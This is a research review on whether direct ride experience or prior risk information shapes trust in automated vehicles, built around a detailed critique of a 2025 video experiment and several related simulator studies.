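# Experience versus prior risk beliefs in trust in automated vehicles

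## Trust, prior risk beliefs and experience in driving automation

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a trip. Few of the people who ride in one, or supervise it from the driver's seat, know how its software works. They judge it instead by what they heard or read before the ride, such as news reports of crashes, advertisements, a friend's story or a safety briefing, and by how they see it drive. Human factors experiments have given conflicting answers on whether this prior information or direct experience shapes trust more.

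If trust depends mainly on experience, a company that wants passengers should offer trial rides and spend its money on removing errors, and a frightening news story will do little lasting harm to trust among people who go on to ride. If prior beliefs persist, briefings and press coverage will keep affecting trust even after people have used the vehicle, and an exaggerated advertisement could leave a driver overconfident well after the car has performed badly enough to warrant doubt.

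Prior risk beliefs may also affect who gets any experience of driving automation. In their influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See observe that people tend to reject automation they do not trust. Someone who thinks automated taxis are dangerous, for example, may never book one. An experiment in which every participant sees the same drive does not capture this effect, so it could find a small effect of belief even if belief keeps many people from ever riding in an automated vehicle.

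### Trust, reliance and perceived risk

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A passenger who knew exactly what the vehicle would do next, or who had nothing to lose, would not need to trust it.

Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system switched on or looking away from the road. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is in the middle of this sequence, so other factors can affect whether a person acts on it. A driver may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own driving also affect reliance.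 Evidence on how closely trust and reliance are related is mixed. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) cites several driving studies in which people who trusted the automation less watched the road more, and others that found no such correlation. A study that records only whether drivers took the wheel therefore does not measure their trust.

Perceived risk here means how dangerous a person judges a drive to be, rated during or after it. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in artificial intelligence, distinguishes perceived risk from trust, although the two are easily treated as opposites. It compares the two works that researchers cite most often for a definition of trust. Lee and See's treats trust as an attitude, and the other, from 1995, treats it as an intention. The paper reconciles them by proposing that people weigh trust, as an attitude, against perceived risk to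 form an intention to trust. On this account, two people who trust a vehicle equally can choose differently because one thinks the trip is more dangerous.

### One rainy ride, three kinds of risk

Suppose a woman books an automated taxi a week after reading about a crash that convinced her such vehicles are unsafe. That conviction is her prior risk belief, which she holds before she has seen this taxi drive. During the ride, heavy rain cuts visibility and leaves water on the road. This is situational risk, a danger in the driving situation itself, whether or not she notices it. After the ride, she rates the drive five out of seven for danger, and this rating is her perceived risk.

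Her rating of five could have come from the news report, the rain, or the vehicle's performance, such as braking late for a cyclist. So a researcher can learn little about the influence of prior beliefs from a correlation between danger and trust ratings taken after a drive, since the drive itself may have produced both.

Published studies use "risk" to mean different things. In a video experiment, *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) use "risk perception" for the information they gave participants beforehand and "perceived risk" for the rating after each drive. In a driving simulator study of 40 people by Ebinger and colleagues, the high-risk drive combined heavy rain and poor visibility with slight swerves towards the lane marking, and participants were told that half their payment depended on how the drive went.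 They trusted the system less than on an earlier sunny drive, took over control more often and watched the road more. This is good evidence that people respond to immediate danger, but it has no bearing on beliefs held beforehand. It also does not separate the effect of the weather from that of the vehicle's swerving.

### Where a belief and an error enter

Much of this literature uses a three-layer model of trust that Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015 after reviewing more than a decade of experiments on trust in automation. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting, general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust is specific to a particular situation. In driving, it depends on the complexity and risks of the task and on the driver's emotions and mental workload, according to *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023). Learned trust comes from what a person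 knows about the system. Initial learned trust is based on information received before any interaction, while dynamic learned trust changes during use as the person sees what the system does.

The passenger's news report affects initial learned trust. *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020) also uses the example of accident reports that people encounter before they have any contact with a vehicle. In the survey behind that paper, 77.3% of respondents had never had the chance to interact with an automated vehicle, so most of them could base their trust only on disposition and hearsay. Variables tied to disposition predicted trust better than variables tied to prior knowledge. A study that only measures beliefs may therefore overstate their effect, because a cautious temperament could make someone both believe the bad news and distrust the car. Researchers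 avoid this problem by randomly assigning the information participants receive.

The late braking affects dynamic learned trust. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming assistants, describes a loop in which a person's reliance on the system affects how well the joint task goes, the person notices the result, and their dynamic learned trust changes, which in turn changes how much they rely on the system. A smooth ride repeats this loop many times, while an error is a single repetition.

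The layers of trust overlap more than the diagram shows. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) includes system performance and perceived risk among the influences on situational trust, so an error could belong to more than one layer. The STS-AD, a questionnaire that many driving studies use to measure situational trust, also includes an item on whether the situation was risky. When comparing belief with experience, whether a study measured trust in one drive or in the vehicle generally matters more than which layer an error belongs to, because a passenger can give one bad drive a low rating without changing her overall opinion of the vehicle.

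Lee and See give reasons to expect that experience will outweigh prior risk beliefs, and reasons to doubt it. Drawing on research about trust between people, they write that a general predisposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as the relationship progresses. By analogy, an opinion taken from the news should lose weight as rides accumulate. But they also hold that predisposition affects how people interpret new information. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) includes this effect in its model of trust in automated driving, in which current beliefs and attitudes affect how the driver interprets the system's behaviour. For example, a nervous passenger may interpret a firm stop as a near miss, while a confident one may interpret it as good reflexes. If so, prior beliefs influence trust through experience, and it is partly a mistake to treat the two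 as competing. Kraus et al. add that both Lee and See's theory and Hoff and Bashir's had yet to be validated empirically.

Hearsay about a system can influence people even when their own experience contradicts it. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to a warning system. In a 1995 experiment described by Lee and See, gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this slowing, even though the participants experienced the alarms themselves. Warning systems are very different from automated cars, and the experiment shows only that hearsay can have this effect.

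A passenger can also learn little about crash rates from a single ride. If one fleet crashes once in 100,000 miles and another once in 200,000, a ten-mile trip ends without a crash 99.99% of the time in the first and 99.995% of the time in the second. Arriving unharmed is almost no evidence of which fleet she rode with, however much she has learned about its braking, so it gives her little reason to give up a prior belief about crash rates. An observed error is far more informative about the things she can see, such as how the vehicle handles roadworks.

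### What the human has to do

What an error means also depends on who has to deal with it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard reference, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), three of which matter here.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to correct the system at any moment. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

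At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving while it is on, and the human may do something else, such as watch a film. The human must still respond when the vehicle signals them to resume driving (a take-over request) and must notice certain vehicle failures. According to Ebinger and colleagues, the first approved Level 3 car on sale was a Mercedes-Benz, in 2022.

At Level 4 (high automation), the system does not need a human to take over within the conditions it is designed for. If something fails, it stops the vehicle safely by itself. The woman in the rainy taxi is riding at Level 4, so she gains experience as a passenger. A Level 2 driver gains experience by supervising the system, and a participant who sees a recording gains it by watching. These experiences provide different kinds of evidence about performance, so a result from one may not hold for the others.

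SAE International defines the levels of driving automation by the role the design expects of the human, regardless of what the human does. Someone who watches a film while using a Level 2 system is still the driver, but is relying on the system as if it had a higher level of automation.

The levels also help determine what counts as an error. Kraus et al. distinguish system limitations from malfunctions. A limitation occurs when the road or conditions exceed what the system was designed for and it issues a take-over request, while a malfunction is a sudden fault within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 car that hands back control at the end of the motorway is therefore working as intended. The driver may still think less of it, and Kraus et al. expected this because people tend to assume automation will be nearly perfect.

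Whether a gain in trust is desirable depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust; driving researchers often call the shortfall undertrust. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. The appropriate amount of trust depends on the level of automation, so trust that suits a Level 4 taxi could be fatal in a Level 2 car.

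Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. An experiment that compares a flawless drive with a disastrous one can show that people distinguish the extremes, but not that they would notice the small improvements to a good system that most engineering work produces.

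Neither prior beliefs nor experience is inherently better for calibrating trust. A single perfect ride in a car with rare but serious faults wrongly raises trust, and an accurate warning beforehand would counter this effect.

### Three meanings of "experience outweighs belief"

Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that trust "might be more experience-based than shaped by prior beliefs". This can be read as three different claims, which an example with invented numbers helps to distinguish. Suppose researchers measure trust on a seven-point scale, some participants read a warning about automated vehicles before the drive, and some see the vehicle make errors.

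The weakest claim is that experience has the larger average effect. If errors lower trust by two points and the warning lowers it by half a point, both measured after the drive, experience has the larger effect but belief still matters. A transport agency that stopped its briefings because of this result would lose the half-point effect. To support the claim, researchers need to assign both treatments at random, measure both effects on the same scale and test the difference between them. Finding that only one effect is statistically significant does not test that difference. The result also holds only for the treatments used. A gruesome crash film, for example, might lower trust more than slightly jerky braking does. An average can also hide differences between people. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other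 people's changed relatively little.

A second possible claim is that the effect of prior beliefs disappears once people have experience. For example, the warned group might score a full point lower on trust than everyone else before the drive and the same after it. To show this, researchers have to measure trust in the same way before and after the drive and find that an initial gap closed. Such data are scarce because most earlier work, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. A careful design would also include people who wait for the same length of time without a drive, since the memory of a warning can fade even without experience.

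A statistically insignificant result is weak support for the strongest claim, that prior risk beliefs have no effect on trust. If the best estimate of a warning's effect is 0.1 points, but the data are compatible with an effect of up to 0.7, the study hasn't ruled out an effect large enough to matter. To show that there is no meaningful effect, researchers have to specify in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. They also need a manipulation check showing that the warning changed participants' beliefs about the danger. Without one, a null result may only mean that participants didn't take the warning seriously.

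## A video experiment that compared risk information with vehicle errors

Researchers have to vary prior information and vehicle performance separately to learn which has more influence on trust. Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, varied them together because they were studying emotion and wanted one group with low trust and one with high trust. Of their 105 online participants, some read that self-driving vehicles have more accidents than human drivers, then watched one crash into an overturned lorry. The rest read about safety benefits, then watched eight clips of vehicles handling difficult situations well. Trust after the videos differed clearly between the groups, but nobody read about the benefits and then saw the crash, so we can't tell how much the reading contributed to the difference.

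Avetisyan and colleagues tested the missing combinations in a video experiment posted in April 2025. (The two papers share a first author, whose name is spelled differently in each.) They gave each participant alarming information, reassuring information or none, then showed everyone both a bad ride and a good one.

### The design and the order of measurements

The team recruited 70 people, 42 men and 28 women with a mean age of about 25, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The high-risk group received a short introduction and a video meant to make automated vehicles seem dangerous. The low-risk group received an introduction and a video meant to make them seem safe, and the control group received neither. All 70 then watched the same two recordings of real rides.

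In the recording with errors, the vehicle fails to get through a construction zone. The fleet's remote support team gives it incorrect guidance, and the passenger gets no clear explanation of why the vehicle has stopped or needs help. At one point the vehicle turns abruptly and stops, blocking part of the road. In the recording without errors, the vehicle obeys traffic law, accelerates and brakes smoothly, and responds to pedestrians and parked cars, while the passenger gets clear information from the display and the app. The recordings differ in more than the presence of errors, so "performance" in this experiment refers to all the differences between them.

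Participants first gave consent, were fitted with heart rate and skin conductance sensors, and rested for a minute. They answered questions about their background and dispositional trust before receiving any information about risk. They then received the risk information and immediately completed a ten-item questionnaire on initial learned trust. Next, they watched two recordings with a one-minute break between them. After each recording, they rated their trust on the STS-AD, how risky the drive had seemed, and how strongly they had felt each of 19 emotions, such as "grateful", "nervous" and "humiliated". Some participants saw the errors in the first recording and others in the second, so practice or boredom should not favour either ride. Participants could still compare the two rides, though, which may have widened the difference between their ratings.

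This design measures the effect of performance more precisely than the effect of information. Each person rated both the good ride and the bad one, so comparing the two ratings cancels out much of the variation in temperament. To measure the effect of information, the researchers have to compare different people, about 23 in each group if the groups were equal in size, and differences in how cautious those people are add noise. An effect of information therefore has to be larger than an effect of performance for the experiment to detect it reliably.

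### Results for trust and perceived risk

The three groups started with similar dispositional trust (F(2,67) = 0.54, p = .585). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and it would be near 1 by chance alone. After the risk information, the groups differed strongly in initial learned trust (F(2,67) = 24.94, p < .001), with group membership accounting for about 43% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = .426). The high-risk group trusted automated vehicles less than the control group did (p = .017), and the low-risk group trusted them more (p < .001).

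A few minutes of information therefore changed trust substantially. In the 2022 experiment, Avetisian and colleagues had used almost the same texts but found no significant difference in initial learned trust (p = .429). In 2025 the team added a video to each text and ran the sessions in a laboratory, and either change might explain the stronger result.

This comparison also served as the manipulation check. Avetisyan and colleagues checked whether the information had changed trust, but did not ask participants before the rides how dangerous they believed automated vehicles to be. A changed belief about danger is the most natural explanation for the changed trust, but the study, which was meant to weigh prior risk beliefs against experience, measured those beliefs only indirectly.

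After participants had watched a ride, their ratings of perceived risk did not differ significantly between the information groups (F(2,67) = 0.59, p = .555). Vehicle errors raised perceived risk substantially (F(1,67) = 81.28, p < .001, eta squared = .548), and this increase did not differ significantly between the groups (interaction p = .759).

Avetisyan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a warning might reduce the effect of an error on perceived risk. This is plausible, since someone who expects trouble should be less surprised by it. Average perceived risk rose by 1.54 points from the good ride to the bad one in the control group but by only 1.28 in the high-risk group. But the increase was almost as small in the low-risk group, at 1.33 points, and those participants had heard that the vehicles were safe. If these differences are more than noise, the warning alone can't explain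 them.

In the trust ratings too, performance had a large effect and information had a small effect or none. The table gives each group's mean on the seven-point scale, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Risk information | Trust after the ride with errors | Trust after the ride without errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 3.22 (0.70) | 5.12 (0.61) | 1.90 |
| None (control) | 3.39 (0.95) | 5.18 (0.89) | 1.79 |
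| Low-risk | 3.49 (0.96) | 5.35 (0.55) | 1.86 |

Every group trusted the error-free vehicle nearly two points more than the one that made errors, rating it well above the middle of the scale rather than slightly below. After both rides, trust was lowest in the high-risk group and highest in the low-risk group, as one would expect from the information they were given, but these groups differed by only about a quarter of a point.

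The team tested these differences with a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that accounts for each participant giving two ratings. Error-free performance raised trust by 1.84 points (p < .001). The coefficient for risk information was −0.04 (p = .745), and its interaction with performance was again not significant.

### What the risk coefficient leaves out

The figure of −0.04 does not measure the whole effect of the risk information, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the information had stopped mattering. Avetisyan and colleagues adjusted for driving experience, willingness to take risks, dispositional trust and initial learned trust. The first three describe what participants were like when they arrived, but the team measured initial learned trust after the risk information and had just shown that the information changed it.

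Suppose a warning lowers a participant's initial trust, and she then trusts the vehicle a little less after each ride because she started lower. A model that compares only people with equal initial trust removes this effect of the warning, so its risk coefficient covers only the influence, if any, that the warning had in other ways. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, warn about a closely related mistake, in which researchers treat a variable affected by the treatment as a background characteristic. This can bias their estimate of the treatment's direct effect.

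The reported results suggest some influence by this route. Avetisyan and colleagues describe initial learned trust as a significant positive predictor of trust after the rides, although the coefficient in the paper has a minus sign (−0.249, p < .01). If the description is right and the sign is a misprint, a participant who began one point higher ended about a quarter of a point higher. They attribute this to people's previous experience with automated systems. But participants answered the questionnaire moments after receiving the risk information, so their scores must also reflect what they had just read and watched.

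None of this shows that the information had a lasting effect. Initial learned trust could predict later trust simply because trusting people give high ratings on both questionnaires, and the quarter-point gap in the table could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The analysis of perceived risk, which did not include these adjustments, also found no significant effect of information. Still, the coefficient of −0.04 is poor evidence about whether the effect lasted, and the raw means in the table are better evidence.

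The ten-item questionnaire before the rides measured trust in automated vehicles in general, while the STS-AD afterwards measured trust in the ride that participants had just watched. The team did not repeat the first questionnaire after the rides, so the results do not show whether the high-risk group's general trust recovered and closed the gap that the information had opened.

### Emotions as a possible route from errors to trust

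The experiment's main aim was to find out whether emotions explain how performance affects trust. To make the 19 emotion ratings easier to work with, the team ran a factor analysis, which combines ratings that rise and fall together. It produced four factors: hostility (feelings such as scorn and resentment), confidence ("confident", "secure", "happy", "grateful" and "respectful"), anxiety (fear and nervousness) and loneliness ("lonely" and "isolated"). Together they account for about 74% of the variation in the ratings.

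Risk information had no significant effect on any of the four, and the team dropped it from the emotion analysis. That analysis therefore covers only performance and does not compare experience with belief.

Avetisyan and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. With hostility as the mediator, for example, error-free driving lowered hostility by 1.64 points, and each additional point of hostility was associated with 0.13 points less trust when performance was held constant. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.21 points of trust, about 11% of the 1.85-point total effect of performance in this analysis. The table shows the reported results for all four factors.

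| Emotion factor | Change when the ride had no errors | Indirect effect on trust | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +2.03 | 0.87 | 47% |
| Anxiety | −1.37 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Hostility | −1.64 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Loneliness | −0.55 | 0.01 (not significant) | 1% |

According to these figures, almost half of the effect of errors on trust occurs because errors make people feel less confident. The shares should not be added together, because the team analysed each factor in a separate model. A person who feels anxious during a ride probably feels less confident too, so the same part of the effect can be counted in more than one row.

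Some of the numbers are also uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. Each additional point of confidence was associated with 0.52 points more trust, and multiplying this by 2.03 gives 1.06 rather than the reported 0.87, which would raise the share to 57%. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items in a scale agree with one another, is .833 for anxiety and .599 for loneliness in the text, but these values are swapped in the table. If the table is correct, the 18% for anxiety comes from a rather unreliable scale.

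A more fundamental problem is that participants rated their emotions and their trust together after the same video. The analysis assumes that errors change feelings, which then change trust. But a participant might first decide that the vehicle is untrustworthy and feel anxious as a result. A model with that order would fit the data equally well, because the ratings were made together. For this reason, Schuler and colleagues recommend measuring the mediator (here, emotion) before the outcome (trust), with enough time between them for the first to affect the second.

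The research group has assumed different causal directions in different papers. In 2022, Avetisian and colleagues asked about the same 19 emotions and concluded that higher trust increased positive emotions and reduced negative ones, even though participants had rated their emotions first. Three years later, a paper with two of the same authors treated emotion as the cause and trust as the result. Neither experiment can establish which direction is correct.

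Randomisation does not help here either. Because every participant saw both recordings in a varied order, the team can say with some assurance that the difference between the recordings changed people's feelings and their trust, but they did not control how confident anyone felt. As *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains, researchers usually cannot assign people to a level of the mediator, since it results from each person's response to the treatment. For example, one viewer of the construction-zone ride might notice that the vehicle is blocking the road while another is looking at the scenery. The attentive viewer may well feel less confident and also trust the vehicle less, without the feeling having caused the distrust. The model allows for stable differences between people, but not for differences in how closely they watched a particular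 ride.

Confidence may also be too close to trust to count as a separate step. The widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an empirically determined scale of trust in automated systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) includes the items "I am confident in the system" and "The system provides security". Avetisyan and colleagues measured trust with a different questionnaire, but "confident" and "secure" are two of the five words in their confidence factor. If that factor partly measures trust itself, we would expect it to carry the largest share, and the 47% is little evidence about the role of emotion.

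A stronger test would change people's emotions directly and see whether their trust changes too. *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026) did this with an automated aid. The procedure induced certain emotions, but these had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general propensity to trust, however, strongly predicted their initial trust. These results count somewhat against the idea that feelings drive trust, but they don't refute it, since anxiety induced by an experimenter may not affect trust in the same way as anxiety caused by a vehicle stopping in the wrong place.

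Errors lowered trust by nearly two points. The comparison of this effect with that of risk information does not depend on whether errors lowered trust through feelings, judgements of the vehicle's competence or both.

### How Avetisyan and colleagues interpret the result

The authors write in the abstract that trust "might be more experience-based", but elsewhere they are more confident. In a discussion heading they write that performance "dominates" risk perception, and they also write that direct experience overshadowed the effect of the information. The word "might" suits the evidence better. The experiment supports the claim that these errors had a larger average effect on ratings of these rides than this information did, but it does not show that experience would outweigh a belief that someone had held for years.

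The researchers note that the session was short, which may have given immediate experience an advantage over prior beliefs. This could help explain the result, but it also limits it. Participants rated each ride as soon as it ended, when the abrupt stop or the smooth turn was fresh in their minds. If the researchers had asked a month later whether they would book an automated taxi, participants might have forgotten the details of the ride and remembered an accident statistic, or the reverse. The experiment did not include a later measurement to test this.

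The authors mainly advise companies to put error-free performance first, and they warn that "even relatively minor errors can significantly erode trust". The advice to reduce errors fits the results, but the warning about minor errors goes beyond them because the only flawed ride participants saw had several serious failures. A wrong turn that the vehicle corrects within seconds might lower trust by far less than two points, or not at all.

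They also recommend features that make passengers feel confident, such as clear communication and smooth, predictable driving, and suggest that building confidence may increase trust more than reducing hostility or anxiety would. This comparison depends on the mediation analysis, so the same doubts about cause and effect apply. A calm voice and a well-designed screen could also lead passengers to overtrust a vehicle that still can't handle roadworks.

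Avetisyan and colleagues acknowledge two main limits on how far their findings generalize. Most participants were university students and other young adults, and older people or more experienced drivers may react differently to both errors and risk information. There is weak evidence of such a difference in their data, where each additional year of driving was associated with about 0.04 points less trust, a result just short of statistical significance (p = .065). The sample's mean age was about 25, so it can't support extrapolating this to twenty years of driving, which would imply a drop of almost a point. The association also wouldn't show whether experienced drivers give more weight to what they have heard or to what they see.

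The authors also acknowledge that the exposure was brief. Each participant watched one bad ride and one good one, and the authors call for studies that follow people over longer periods, since trust changes with repeated use. A regular passenger might see fifty uneventful rides for every one like the construction-zone ride. With only two recordings in a single session, the experiment could not test whether a bad ride would still lower her trust by two points after fifty good ones, or whether an alarming news story would matter more or less to her by then.

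## How studies change beliefs about risk before a ride

Most researchers who test whether a risk belief persists after a ride give participants the belief beforehand, because random assignment then rules out temperament as an explanation for the results. They have used crash statistics, briefings on what a system cannot do, news items and brand names. Some show participants ten successes or ten failures before the ride, which is already a form of experience. A few instead measure the beliefs participants already hold.

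### Beliefs about automated vehicles and beliefs about one system

A passenger may believe both that automated vehicles in general crash too often and that the taxi she has booked handles roadworks badly. A smooth trip through roadworks is good evidence against the second belief, but almost no evidence about crash rates. After the ride, she can reasonably think that this taxi drove well and that automated taxis are still too dangerous for her children.

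A person's general belief can therefore stay unchanged after a ride and have no effect on how they rate it, but a belief about the system itself should affect the rating because the ride tests that belief.

Crash statistics mainly change general beliefs about risk. They describe danger directly, and an experimenter can change the number and nothing else. Briefings on a system's limits change beliefs about that system, and they resemble the information in a new car's owner's manual. But they also teach people what to do when the system fails, so a briefed driver may behave differently without trusting the car any less.

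### The crash figures in the 2025 scripts

Avetisyan and colleagues used crash statistics to change participants' beliefs about risk. Their high-risk group read that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers, and 0.36 injuries per crash, compared with 0.25.

The text seems to contradict itself on how bad these crashes are. Its opening sentence describes the injuries as less serious than those in ordinary crashes, but the figures at the end show more injuries per crash. Both can be true if the crashes injure more people but less seriously, but the text doesn't explain this. A participant who remembered only the opening would have remembered a warning that was also reassuring, which may have weakened the treatment.

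The script's use of "now" is a bigger problem, because the figures date from October 2015, nine and a half years before the experiment appeared. That month, *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) compared self-driving test cars with conventional traffic. A Government Technology article about the report gives the same four numbers in nearly the same words as the script.

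Schoettle and Sivak used data from Google, Delphi and Audi, whose self-driving cars had covered about 1.2 million miles. At 9.1 crashes per million miles and 0.36 injuries per crash, that is about eleven crashes and four injuries. The 95% confidence intervals for self-driving and conventional vehicles overlapped, so Schoettle and Sivak could not rule out that self-driving cars had a lower crash rate. They also found that the self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the crashes and that injuries were less severe overall, which explains the script's puzzling first sentence. The fleet had only 50 vehicles, which the companies had tested mostly in mild conditions, as Fortune (2015) noted. Of these caveats, the script mentions only the milder injuries.

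Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, about 225 times the distance behind the 2015 figures. Waymo calculates that its vehicles were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, or roughly 185 instead of an expected 1,025 or so. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction was 95%.

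Waymo's numbers can't simply replace Schoettle and Sivak's, which estimate the rate of all crashes, however slight, while Waymo's headline figures concern injuries. Waymo is also judging its own product. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarised in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles in four markets, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The evidence covers one company on certain streets, so it doesn't establish that automated vehicles in general are safe. But the Institute's data run from 2021 to 2024, so the script was already badly out of date for Waymo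 when participants read it.

An experiment on beliefs can use outdated figures, because a belief that participants accept has the same effect on trust whether or not it is true. But the age of the figures matters for two reasons. Participants who followed the news may have doubted them. The figures also describe test cars from 2015, whereas the passenger in the error-free recording uses the Waymo app, so a viewer could accept every number and still think it had little to do with the car on the screen. The experiment would then compare the effect of a general belief with that of evidence about a particular vehicle. Because participants rate that vehicle's ride, the comparison would favour the evidence from the start.

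The low-risk group read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, that more than 35,000 people die on American roads each year, and that self-driving vehicles have the potential to remove this error. Their text gave no figure for how well automated vehicles drive, and it ended by praising driver assistance, which leaves the human in charge. The other group read a safety record instead, so the experiment can't show whether participants responded to the level of danger or to the type of argument. Using two versions of one text that differed only in the crash rate would have avoided this problem.

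### Test reports, brand names and situational risk

In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 online participants to a Level 3 system and gave each a one-page report on an imaginary test of its functions. The report described the system's reliability as either high or low. They also varied the manufacturer, using six car brands that they had sorted into below-average, average and above-average reputation.

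Both the test report and the brand changed trust. The report had more influence on participants with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Kraus and colleagues had expected this from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which some people weigh the arguments and others rely on a shortcut, such as a familiar name. The effect of prior information therefore depends on who receives it, and a sample of university students might respond more to accident statistics, and less to a brand, than the public would.

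Brand reputation has one advantage over text written for an experiment: participants formed their opinion of the brand long before they arrived, so the experimenter only has to remind them of it. But reputation also covers comfort, price and prestige, so if a respected brand raises trust, we can't conclude that people thought the car was less dangerous. Kraus and colleagues studied how trust forms before first use. They showed that a brand name and a page of text can create a prior, but not whether it would last after a drive.

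In a preliminary experiment for *No Risk No Trust* (2019), Li and colleagues found that participants judged the risk of nine driving scenarios by the type of traffic and by abnormal behaviour from vehicles. The main experiment crossed introductory information about the automation's reliability with situational risk. Participants reported the most trust, and saw the least risk in the automation, when they had read that the system was highly reliable and were driving in a low-risk situation.

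So the information still mattered when Li and colleagues also varied how dangerous the surroundings were. This does not conflict with Avetisyan and colleagues' findings, because a system that fails in front of a driver gives her reason to think the description of the car was wrong, and a busy road does not. We cannot tell from the most favourable combination alone whether the description or the road had more influence. The wording of the description is a further complication. Jue Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, varied whether participants read a positive or a negative description of reliability.

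### News items that changed little

Most people learn about automated vehicles from the news, so real articles are a more natural way to change beliefs than a paragraph of statistics. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues asked 31 people to read two articles from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, and watch a video from an online magazine. The participants then spent 45 minutes in an automated car in a driving simulator. The team excluded three people who had used such automation before, which left 14 women and 14 men aged 21 to 28.

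All participants answered the same trust questions at the start, after the media and after the drive. The table shows mean trust on a seven-point scale.

| | At the start | After the media | After the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.45 | 4.71 | 4.95 |
| Men | 5.30 | 5.49 | 5.29 |

Neither the media nor the drive changed trust significantly, but both treatments were too balanced to show that beliefs and experience don't matter. The team deliberately chose neutral coverage. One article described risks and technical limits, and in the other a journalist grew confident after a nervous start in a prototype on an American highway. Readers may have found as much to reassure them as to worry them. During the drive, the car drove itself without trouble for long stretches, but five times the driver had six seconds to take over before reaching a broken-down vehicle. Eight of the 15 people the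 researchers interviewed afterwards thought this was too short. All participants had also heard about the system's limits before they answered the first questionnaire, so even their starting scores reflect some prior information.

The media did change other opinions. After reading and watching, participants expected less comfort from automated driving but more enjoyment, with expected enjoyment rising from about 2.6 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. After the drive, enjoyment fell back to 2.5. Feldhütter and colleagues suggest that the video, which featured a BMW, had led people to associate automation with sporty driving, and that 45 minutes of automated driving corrected that impression.

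Men's trust was 0.85 points higher than women's at the start and 0.78 points higher after participants read the media, both significant differences, but only 0.34 points higher after the drive. The drive may have narrowed a gap that participants brought with them and that reading had barely changed, though with 14 people in each group this is only weak evidence.

### A briefing that changed how drivers behaved

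Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction Matters*, obtained the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that experience soon replaces prior information. They gave 40 drivers an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust, then put them in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway for 17 minutes. The drive included three situations in which the driver might take control. Taking over was optional in the first and third, but necessary in the second to avoid hitting an obstacle. Between these situations, participants had another task to do.

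The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust and clear differences in behaviour. Drivers in the trust-promoted group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. In the critical situation they took control an average of 1,154 milliseconds later, and at 120 km/h a car covers about 38 metres in that time. Their smallest time-to-collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes) was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the trust-lowered group. If each group had 20 drivers and the introduction made no difference, all six collisions would fall in the same group about 2% of the time.

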